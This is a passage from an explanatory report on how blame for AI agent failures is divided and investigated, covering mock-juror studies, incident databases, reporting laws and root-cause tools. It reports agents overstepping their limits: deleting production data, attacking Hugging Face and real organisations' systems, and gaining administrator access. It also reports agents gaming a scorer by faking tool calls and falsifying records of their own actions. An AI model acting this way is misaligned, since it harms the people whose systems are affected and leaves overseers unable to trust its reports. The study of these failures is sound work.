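| Party | Should it have prevented the loss? | Could it have? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store owner (victim) | Yes, he had promised to manage the server | Yes, by backing up and labelling the files | 3 |
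| AI company | No, it did not have to check who owned the data | Yes, by making the agent ask before deleting | 2 |
| Restaurant owner (user) | No, he had no role in managing the server | Yes, by mentioning the store's data | 2 |

The company's row is questionable because a company may have a duty to make its agent ask before deleting any file, even if it has no duty to check who owns each one. A participant who thought so would have given the company and the store owner the same rank.

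In the first round, participants answered yes-or-no questions about these factors and then divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and in the second round participants divided the fault among the other three. In the third round, participants learned how the law converts percentages of fault into money owed, and an on-screen calculator showed each party's share.

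The ranking predicted fairly well which parties would receive more fault. In the second round, when two parties had both caused the harm by accident, the higher-ranked one received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs. Assigning the same shares at random would have given about 58%. But when a participant gave two parties identical answers on every factor, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% if shares were assigned at random.

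This weakness is understandable, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how easy a precaution was or how strong a duty was. The AI company could have protected every customer with one feature, while the restaurant owner would have had to think of something he had no obvious reason to mention. Predicting the order correctly is also less impressive than it looks, because participants had just answered questions about the same factors.

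On average, participants put about 41% of the fault for the deletion on the store owner. But in one group of 51 participants who judged this case, 17 gave him between 50% and 70%, which would leave him with no compensation in a state that bars claims by victims who are half at fault.

### Where the AI's share went

About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their two cases. Participants did so in 37% of the answers about the deleted data and 40% of those about the leaked novel, but much less often in the two cases where the company had not contributed to the harm. One participant gave the agent 65% of the fault for the deletion because it had not checked with anyone, and thought the company deserved no separate blame. Another gave the agent 35% but reasoned that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

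When these participants could no longer blame the AI, they often shifted some of its share to the victim, the user or both, instead of giving it all to the company. This happened in 73% of the sets of answers that had blamed the AI. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage".

Much of the leakage could be arithmetic, since everyone else's percentage rises if a participant removes the AI's share and scales up the others to total 100%. After allowing for that, the researchers still found leakage in 27% of the answers. This lower figure is better evidence of a mistake than the higher one, which counts any blame the company did not absorb as leakage, even though people can reasonably disagree about whether the company should absorb it all.

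Three participants illustrate the difference. Each first assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked novel to the author, 40% to the AI company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. The table shows their second answers and what the author would recover if each defendant paid only its own share.

| What the participant did | Author | Company | Editor | Author recovers | If the editor cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
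| Gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Scaled up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Moved blame to the author and editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The third participant's answer is hard to defend. The participant learned only that software cannot be a defendant, and nothing new about the author or the company, yet more than doubled the fault assigned to the author and cut the company's by a quarter.

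Every participant in the experiment divided fault first with the AI as an option and then without it, which real jurors do not normally do. The results therefore cannot show how people would have answered if the AI had never been an option. The participants also worked alone from a paragraph of text, with no witnesses, lawyers or fellow jurors to challenge them. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up, so the sample was probably better educated and more patient than many juries.

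### Do jurors adjust the percentages to change the award?

Some liability rules depend on a threshold, so a sympathetic juror might adjust the percentages to help the victim. In the data case, after learning about a 50% limit on the victim's fault, one participant lowered the store owner's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save his award. The participant's written explanation barely changed.

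Another participant first put 10% of the fault for the leaked novel on the AI company. After learning that a company at 51% might have to pay the whole award, the participant raised the company's share to exactly 51%, on the assumption that it had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, though nothing in the case description supported this.

Such changes were rare. Of the 258 answers from people who had learned a rule with a threshold, 10 crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 from people who had not. Only 137 of the 258 had started in the range where the researchers thought a crossing most likely, so the experiment had fewer than 258 good chances to detect the effect. Combining all the groups, the researchers estimated that learning such a rule raised the chance of a result that favoured the victim by about four percentage points.

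### The moral crumple zone

This shift of blame to users resembles the moral crumple zone that may have formed around Amazon's engineer after the Kiro outage. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person operating the technology absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

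Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. Operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that accounts of the accident focused on the operators and neglected the people who had left them with misleading instruments.

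A few well-known accidents cannot show how often this happens, but experiments support part of the idea. Avery (2022), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, asked people eligible for jury service about a crash in a semi-autonomous car and a racially biased bail decision. In both cases, a machine handed a decision to a person. Participants put most of the fault on the person who took over, even when the handoff left that person little chance of doing well. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI rather than another person.

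In an experiment for *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations. Those whose software allowed only one action felt less responsible if the drone crashed, but they did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible.

A user who clicks "approve" before a deletion is in much the same position as the driver who takes the wheel at the last moment. These findings suggest that jurors might blame that user heavily, even if the prompt showed only a line of code the user could not understand. None of these experiments tested an approval prompt, but they give reason to doubt that adding one makes the division of blame fairer.

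### When the AI chooses the means

People judge a user much less harshly when he took no part in the final step. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about a man who asked an AI to "generate money quickly", which it did by hacking into bank accounts. In other versions, he ordered the hack himself, or the story included the developer's conduct. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so the scores did not have to add up to a fixed total.

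| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hack | 87 | 47 | Not rated |
| User ordered the hack, and the developer knew of the danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asked only for money | 50 | 74 | Not rated |
| User asked only for money, and the developer did too little safety testing | 36 | 68 | 82 |

How much people blamed the user depended most on who had chosen the illegal means. This agrees with how Yao treats agents that choose a harmful way to reach a user's goal. In the last version, the user's score was only 36, even though he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised against the developer's advice.

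The user's blame score may have fallen from 50 to 36 because participants now had a careless company to blame. Something similar happened when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The tool scored 79, the model 70 and the user only 28. If real jurors think this way, a user's share could depend partly on how many other parties the lawyers bring into the case.

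Of these experiments, that version came closest to separating the lab from the scaffold builder. But participants rated pieces of software, and they might judge the companies behind them differently. Nguyen and colleagues leave the division between those companies mostly to contract, because the companies can negotiate it before or after a loss. That is reasonable if both can pay. If the builder is bankrupt, the victim's compensation may depend on whether a jury also finds the lab at fault.

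Earlier experiments by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, also found that people blame more than one party. The scenarios involved an AI system that rejected a job applicant or failed to recognise a patient's heart attack. Participants heavily blamed both the developers and the employer or hospital that used the system. Lima and colleagues call these organisations "users", but they are deployers in the terms used here. Developers received more blame when the AI's stated reason was that the applicant or patient was a woman, while the hospital's blame depended more on whether the patient died. They suggest that people may blame each party for what it controls, since developers shape how the system decides and organisations choose whether to use it.

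People who hold both parties responsible may still expect developers to pay more. Nguyen and colleagues cite this result from *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, which surveyed 572 people about legal damages in 37 scenarios.

### Should one careless party guarantee the whole award?

Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception that would make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable when they together cause a single loss that cannot be divided. If blame shifts from the AI to a user who has no money, the victim could then collect that share from the deployer. In Nevada and Oregon, each defendant in a negligence case generally pays only its own share, but both states already make similar exceptions for harm from toxic substances.

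The experiment offers some reassurance that jurors would not invent fault for a rich company so that the victim can collect from it. In the kidnapping and diet cases, participants gave the company no fault in 58 answers, and after learning about joint and several liability they changed only 2 of those to give it some. But the researchers did not tell participants whether the user could pay. Jurors at a trial may guess that an individual cannot afford $100,000, which would make them more tempted to blame the company.

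The proposal also doesn't address blame that leaks to the victim. In the third participant's division, if the editor could not pay, the proposal would let the author collect $75,000 from the company instead of $30,000, but it would not restore the $15,000 he lost when his own share of the blame rose from 10% to 25%. In 24% of the answers that had blamed the AI, all of the leaked blame went to the victim.

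Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that small companies would face a heavier burden, but they think the stronger incentive to prevent harm is worth it. Careless users could also have to pay more than their share, which is harder to justify. If the AI company in the novel case went bankrupt, the author could demand the full $75,000 from the editor, whose own share was $45,000. Limiting the exception to companies would prevent this and still protect victims when a user cannot pay.

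Judges could address this shift of blame more directly by telling jurors not to blame the victim more just because the AI cannot bear fault. Avery found that teaching people about handoffs might partly correct their bias against the human who takes over. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a comparable instruction, but it would be easy to add to their experiment.

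## How are agent failures investigated and attributed in practice?

The mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study read a short text that told them what each party had done. After a real failure, investigators have to establish this themselves, and most of the evidence belongs to companies that may be at fault. Regulators, outside researchers, the companies' own staff and the people who run databases all do some of this work, but their access to the facts differs greatly.

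### How two databases recorded the PocketOS deletion

The AI Incident Database collects press reports of harm involving AI. Each entry has a standard sentence naming the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. The OECD's monitor gathers and classifies news reports automatically. Its entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, is an AI-generated summary with no separate fields for developer and deployer.

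| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (lab) | "Developed" the system | Named as the model's maker |
| Anysphere (scaffold builder) | Also "developed" the system | Only its product, Cursor, appears |
| Railway (tool provider) | Its API appears in a list of systems involved | Absent |
| PocketOS (deployer, user and victim) | "Deployed" the system and suffered harm | Suffered harm |
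| Cause | "AI", according to a machine classifier | The agent misinterpreted a routine task |

The word "developed" covers both Anthropic and Anysphere, which made different decisions. Anthropic trained the model that searched for another credential, while Anysphere decided whether a deletion would need confirmation. Counting the entries that list Anthropic as a developer would therefore not separate failures of its training from failures of someone else's scaffold.

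Railway neither developed nor deployed the agent, so the standard sentence leaves it out, however much blame it deserves. Tom's Hardware, one of the three news sources for the entry, reported that Crane blamed Railway's architecture more than the agent, but the coding does not include that judgment. The classifier's answer, "AI", depends on what the press presented as the main cause, and it names the only participant that cannot pay compensation or make amends.

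The OECD summary also repeats the mistaken figure of 30 hours for the outage and wrongly states that all the backups were gone. It lists the incident under real estate, perhaps because PocketOS's customers rent things out, although they rent out cars. Automatic collection lets the monitor cover far more incidents than human editors could, but makes it somewhat less accurate.

Better editing would fix the mistakes in public incident databases but would not reveal what caused the incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that these databases depend on news articles and voluntary submissions, which rarely include an agent's logs. It gives the example of two crashes involving the same model of autonomous vehicle, one triggered by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. A database could list the same technical cause for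 both collisions, although an engineer would have to fix different things.

Incident databases are more useful as evidence that a failure was foreseeable. If a builder's agent erases a live database next year, the builder will find it hard to argue that nobody knew this could happen, because a dated public entry already describes a similar failure.

### Who has to report a failure?

New laws require some companies to report incidents to the authorities. The table sets out who has to report under three of them.

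| Law | Who must report | How quickly | Does it cover a scaffold builder or user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | A builder only if it also trains such a model; users may report but need not |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | A builder only if it is also such a developer; users have no duty |
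| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Without undue delay | A builder only if it also counts as the model's provider; users have no duty |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | 15 days at most, 10 after a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, if the builder sells an agent for a high-risk use such as hiring; a deployer must alert the provider and the authorities, but a private user need not |

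None of these laws would have required a report about PocketOS. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The loss of a booking database falls outside that definition. In Europe, a general coding agent would not normally count as high-risk.

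The Hugging Face attack is a harder case under California's law. Nobody was hurt, but some of the agents falsified records of their own actions. The law covers deception that undermines a developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It also makes an exception for deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception might not apply. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and not their human supervisors.

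The two state laws put the duty to report on the lab because they are mainly concerned with catastrophes, and a dangerous model can cause one through any scaffold. Most of the failures described so far were smaller and depended heavily on permissions, missing confirmations or a host's settings. The companies that control these usually have no duty to tell anyone about a failure. Even a report to California would not help a victim much, because the law exempts such reports from public records requests.

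An incident report also does not necessarily explain why the incident happened. Ezell and colleagues note that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asked companies for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The EU had not yet described how to do this analysis or what information to use.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed outside investigation of an agent failure so far is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

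OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. These covered the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the nature of the test contributed. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI's own investigation. METR could therefore describe what the agents did, but could not determine who at OpenAI should have stopped them.

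The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. Most transcripts were so long that the team relied on AI agents to read them and pick out passages for a person to check.

METR's main finding was that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the inquiry, had reported that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Each task required an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. Many tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. Within hours of setting up the message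 board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to find records of other runs that would show how the scorer worked.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check. The agents could have submitted their generated flags and passed, so the attack was based on a mistake about the scoring.

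Given this finding, removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the reason to cheat, while hiding the answers better would have done little for agents that could already produce them. The test's makers share a little of the blame for those tasks, but METR notes that it is often hard to tell whether someone can exploit a flaw. OpenAI, which launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, had more reason to consider what the agents would do when they got stuck.

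METR also found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained faked tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command while running another. The trials were small. Where agents wrote about tampering with transcripts, they said they aimed to deceive the scorer, not people. Casar had written that they altered records "to avoid detection", which is true only in the sense of detection by the scorer.

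METR's findings depend on records that OpenAI supplied, which may be incomplete. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 from a broader search, some of which METR had already seen. METR then traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that it had slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity. It saw no sign that agents had deleted messages from the board, but it could not rule it out, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July.

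A more serious weakness is that METR could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. The investigators could read the model's stated reasons but could not change the circumstances and see whether it behaved differently. They also relied for much of the analysis on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attacking agents. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that METR could not rule out deliberate deception.

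OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report apart from the basic terms of the inquiry. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. But METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its editing decisions.

Casar objected that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was not the public release of logs he had asked for. He is right about that, and about the narrow dates, which left out the agents' activity in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The findings may still be correct. They are most reliable on what the agents did and wrote during those two and a half weeks, and less reliable on why the agents acted as they did.

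METR had asked for much more in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, and it expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic over a separate set of incidents comes closer to that. Anthropic says METR will have eight weeks, which the two can extend, and will be able to read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and interview staff who are allowed to share confidential information.

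### Inquiries that assign no blame

Under international rules, the sole purpose of an aviation accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, although the parties can use its investigators' factual findings.

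One reason is that people speak more freely when their answers will not be used to punish them. Another is that finding a culprit tends to end an inquiry too soon. Ezell and colleagues describe a system for classifying aviation accidents that starts with the unsafe act and then covers the conditions behind it, the supervision and the organisation. Applied to the Kiro outage, it would start with the deletion and go on to the engineer's overly broad access, the missing second approval and Amazon's policy of giving agents the same permissions as the people operating them, whereas "user error" covers only the beginning of that list.

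Amazon investigates failures through its own procedure, called Correction of Error. Staff record the effects and the sequence of events, keep asking why each cause arose, and give every repair an owner and a deadline. According to the company's guidance, the purpose is not to find someone to blame. Amazon's public explanation of the Kiro outage came much closer to assigning blame than this guidance recommends.

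A no-blame inquiry can also shield the company. Letting engineers report mistakes without fear of dismissal helps everyone, but the company is the main beneficiary when it investigates itself, keeps the result private and then declines to discuss fault. Outsiders learned only from press reports that a reference to AI-assisted changes had disappeared from Amazon's document on its retail outages.

Aviation avoids much of this problem because its investigators work for a public body that can demand evidence and publishes what it finds. Victims can still sue, and courts decide separately who pays. Copying only aviation's refusal to assign blame would protect AI companies without imposing these obligations. A better arrangement would publish the facts, protect individual employees who give evidence, and leave the company's liability to the courts. As Thompson argued about the 11 September commission,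 the investigators' report should still identify whose job it was to prevent the failure. Otherwise nobody will know which job to change.

### How Anthropic revised its explanation

A company can misplace the blame in its early explanation of a failure even when it is willing to criticise itself. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic described three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The exercises came from an outside partner, and the models were told they had no internet access, but somebody had left a connection open by mistake. Because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures. On that account, the fault lay mainly with whoever had set up the exercises.

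In September Anthropic withdrew that judgment. Its researchers had edited the evidence shown to Claude Mythos 5 at chosen points in the transcripts and rerun the model from there. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but carried on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The company found no single root cause for this tendency in its training, although more alignment training reduced it in tests.

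The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. The original instructions had not specified which systems were off limits, and clearer ones might have prevented that attack, which puts more of the blame on the people who wrote the exercise. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, so under the revised explanation the lab shares the blame with the others already held responsible.

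*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls this kind of follow-up "model forensics". It argues that a harmful action alone does not prove that a model has harmful aims, and that closer study of alarming behaviour has mostly turned up innocent explanations. In Anthropic's case the explanation was not innocent, which is a good reason not to infer either harmful aims or an innocent cause from the transcript alone.

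Involving outsiders also helped. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that its staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

### What does a trace have to contain?

Anthropic could run these experiments because it had the model and a full record of what the model had received. Most people who investigate an agent failure have neither. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into the system itself (including training, system prompt and scaffold), the context (including the task, the tools and any hostile text), and errors in how the agent handled what it received. The table adapts their list of useful records to the question of blame.

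| Record | What it can show | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including the system prompt and retrieved text | Whether the model ignored an instruction, never received it or followed an attacker's | Scaffold builder, sometimes the lab |
| The model's written reasoning and proposed actions | Whether the harmful step began with the model | Scaffold builder, sometimes the lab |
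| Permission checks, approvals and the autonomy setting | Whether the scaffold asked, and whether the user agreed | Scaffold builder |
| Each tool call, its credential and the response | Whether the step was within the permissions granted | Scaffold builder and tool provider |
| The state of the files or accounts before and after | What actually changed | Tool provider or deployer |
| Versions, settings and records of recent changes | Whether an update introduced the fault, and how to run the agent again | Lab and scaffold builder |

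Investigators need records of the system's state because an agent's own report can be wrong. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which agents reported finishing a task when the system's state showed otherwise. In one, an agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret but did not properly check that the secret was gone.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing records matter. They collected 220 failures from three agent systems and asked AI investigators to identify the component and the step responsible. With complete records, the investigators found the right component 66% of the time and the exact step 30% of the time. When they could see only each component's outputs, without its inputs or the system's configuration, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Step-level accuracy fell more because a bad output may be a reasonable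 response to a bad input.

Without such records, outsiders could not fully explain EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public documents that the scaffold had not filtered out the hostile email, but not whether the model mistook the attacker's text for a legitimate request or recognised it as hostile and complied anyway. The second would be a more serious failure of the lab's training.

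### Can software find the step that went wrong?

Investigators need help with long records, and since 2025 researchers have been testing whether software can find the cause of a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. People had labeled each failure with the agent responsible, the step where the error occurred and the reason for it. The highest accuracy that software achieved was 53.5% for identifying the agent and only 14.2% for identifying the step.

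Results have since improved, but they depend heavily on the kind of failure. *FALAT* (2026) searches backwards through the steps that depended on one another. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program to compare the steps within a run, using the wording of each record, and rank them by how likely each is to have caused the failure.

| Test | Right agent or component | Exact step |
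|---|---|---|
| *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, best results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *FALAT*, hand-built systems | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| *FALAT*, automatically generated systems | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records and the ability to run the system again | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Duan and colleagues, natural failures from Chen and colleagues' collection | Not tested | 27.1% |
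| Duan and colleagues, deliberately inserted errors | 85.1% | 90.9% |

The last figure is impressive but is weak evidence about real accidents. It comes from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the benchmark's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept only those that then failed. This makes the cause certain, which is very useful for research. But the runs that Duan and colleagues used averaged only about six steps, compared with 27 for the natural failures. When they tried their program on scaffolds it had not seen in training, it found the step 49.0% of the time overall, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always choosing the last step.

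A court could not rely on a tool that finds the right step in about a third of real failures, but an investigator could use it to decide where to start reading. On a set of 126 natural failures, the top three suggestions from Duan and colleagues' method included the right step 78% of the time.

Even a perfect tool would only partly settle who is to blame, because the "agent" it identifies is a component, and one company may have built all the components. At PocketOS, the harmful step was never in doubt. The dispute was about decisions people had made long before the agent started, which led to the token, the missing confirmation and the permanent deletion.

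The benchmarks also have their own rules for assigning blame. If one component invents a fact and a fact-checking component misses it, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. This resembles Burgess's Downstream Principle and has the same weakness. If a user's approval counted as the final check, the rule would blame the user for every deletion they approved, however unreadable the approval prompt was. The human experts who labelled the failures did not always agree at first. Their initial agreement was 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

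### The "responsibility tensor"

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, try to get from components to companies. They would have every agent system keep a list of which company is behind each component, and then calculate each company's share of responsibility for a harm. The calculation starts with the company's causal contribution:

probability of the harm as things were − probability of the harm without that company's relevant decisions

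For example, if a missing confirmation step raised the chance of a deletion from 20% to 100%, the builder's contribution is 0.8. Hu and colleagues multiply this by 1 if a reasonably informed company in that position could have foreseen the harm, and by 0 if not. A company's share of responsibility is proportional to the result. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not.

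The "tensor" is a table whose three dimensions are the company, the harm, and the aspect of responsibility, such as law, professional standards or ethics. A company's overall share is a weighted average of its scores on these aspects. Suppose a builder scores 0.6 on standards and 0.2 on law. Its share is 0.4 with equal weights, but 0.3 if law counts three times as much as standards. If a court used these shares to divide a $100,000 loss, the builder would pay $40,000 under the first weighting and $30,000 under the second.

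Hu and colleagues leave the choice of those weights, which can't be derived from measurement, to "domain-specific governance". They want the parties to record the weights before the agent goes into use, and describe how to set and revise them as an open research question. They argue that writing the weights down at least exposes disagreements about values. This is better than a verdict with no explanation. But if the companies set the weights by contract, the strongest company could choose weights that favour it, and the eventual victim would have no chance to object.

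The formula also ignores how burdensome a precaution would have been, so it leaves out most of preventability. It treats foreseeability as yes-or-no, even though Anthropic warned about credentials in detail and Crane had only a vague idea that agents make mistakes. It doesn't determine how much blame should be left for institutions.

In Hu and colleagues' worked example, an agent browsing the web makes a poorly targeted search and then switches to an outside search engine. A monitoring program flags both actions as signs of likely failure. Hu and colleagues attribute the search to the developer of the agent's search skill, for not setting limits, and the switch to the platform operator, for not enforcing any. The monitor measured only the risk of failure, so these attributions, which may be sensible, rest on human judgments about whose duty it was to prevent it.

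### Who holds the logs, and who can demand them?

All these methods need records, and a victim often has none. The scaffold builder usually has the most complete log, the lab may have a copy of its model's inputs and outputs, and the tool provider knows what its service did. Users may have a transcript, but it rarely includes the system prompt or the permission checks.

The records may also disappear. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for violations of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. Short retention protects the private material that users give to agents, which is a reason not to keep everything forever. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that companies extend after an incident, and longer storage when an agent handles purchases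 or financial decisions. Someone who loses data should therefore immediately ask every company involved to preserve its logs, before deciding whom to blame.

In the United States, victims can ask a court to make companies hand over relevant records, but only after filing a lawsuit. State attorneys general can demand documents while they investigate. A single member of Congress can only request them, and OpenAI did not release its logs when Casar asked. Databases and independent researchers depend on what companies choose to share. When a company withholds records, a court can make up for some of the missing evidence by drawing conclusions against that company, as Yao proposes and the EU's new product liability rules partly require.

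These powers work best when the victim knows which companies to ask. In a 2026 blog post for a law journal at Berkeley, Anita Srinivasan describes systems in which one company's agent splits up a task and passes the parts to agents from other companies. Software chooses those agents while the task is running, so the user and even the deployer may not know which companies took part. Each company may have a complete log of its own agent's work while nobody has a record of what passed between the agents. A court would need that record if the harm came from a misunderstanding between two agents.

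Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry at every handoff that records the agent's identity, instructions and output, and the company that built it. Agents would also need verifiable identities so that investigators could connect the name in a log to a company. Technical standards for both are in development. Agents in METR's inquiry learned to falsify the record of their own tool calls, so a further safeguard would be for the sender and the receiver each to keep a log outside their agents' reach. An investigator could then compare the two.

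Srinivasan also thinks legislators should decide in advance how to divide liability in such cases. One option is to presume that the company behind the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. That company let its software choose the other agents, and it is in the best position to insist that they keep proper records. The presumption would sometimes be unfair to a company whose agent passed on clear instructions that another agent ignored. But the company could prove this with a log of the handoff, whereas the victim would have had no way to find out.
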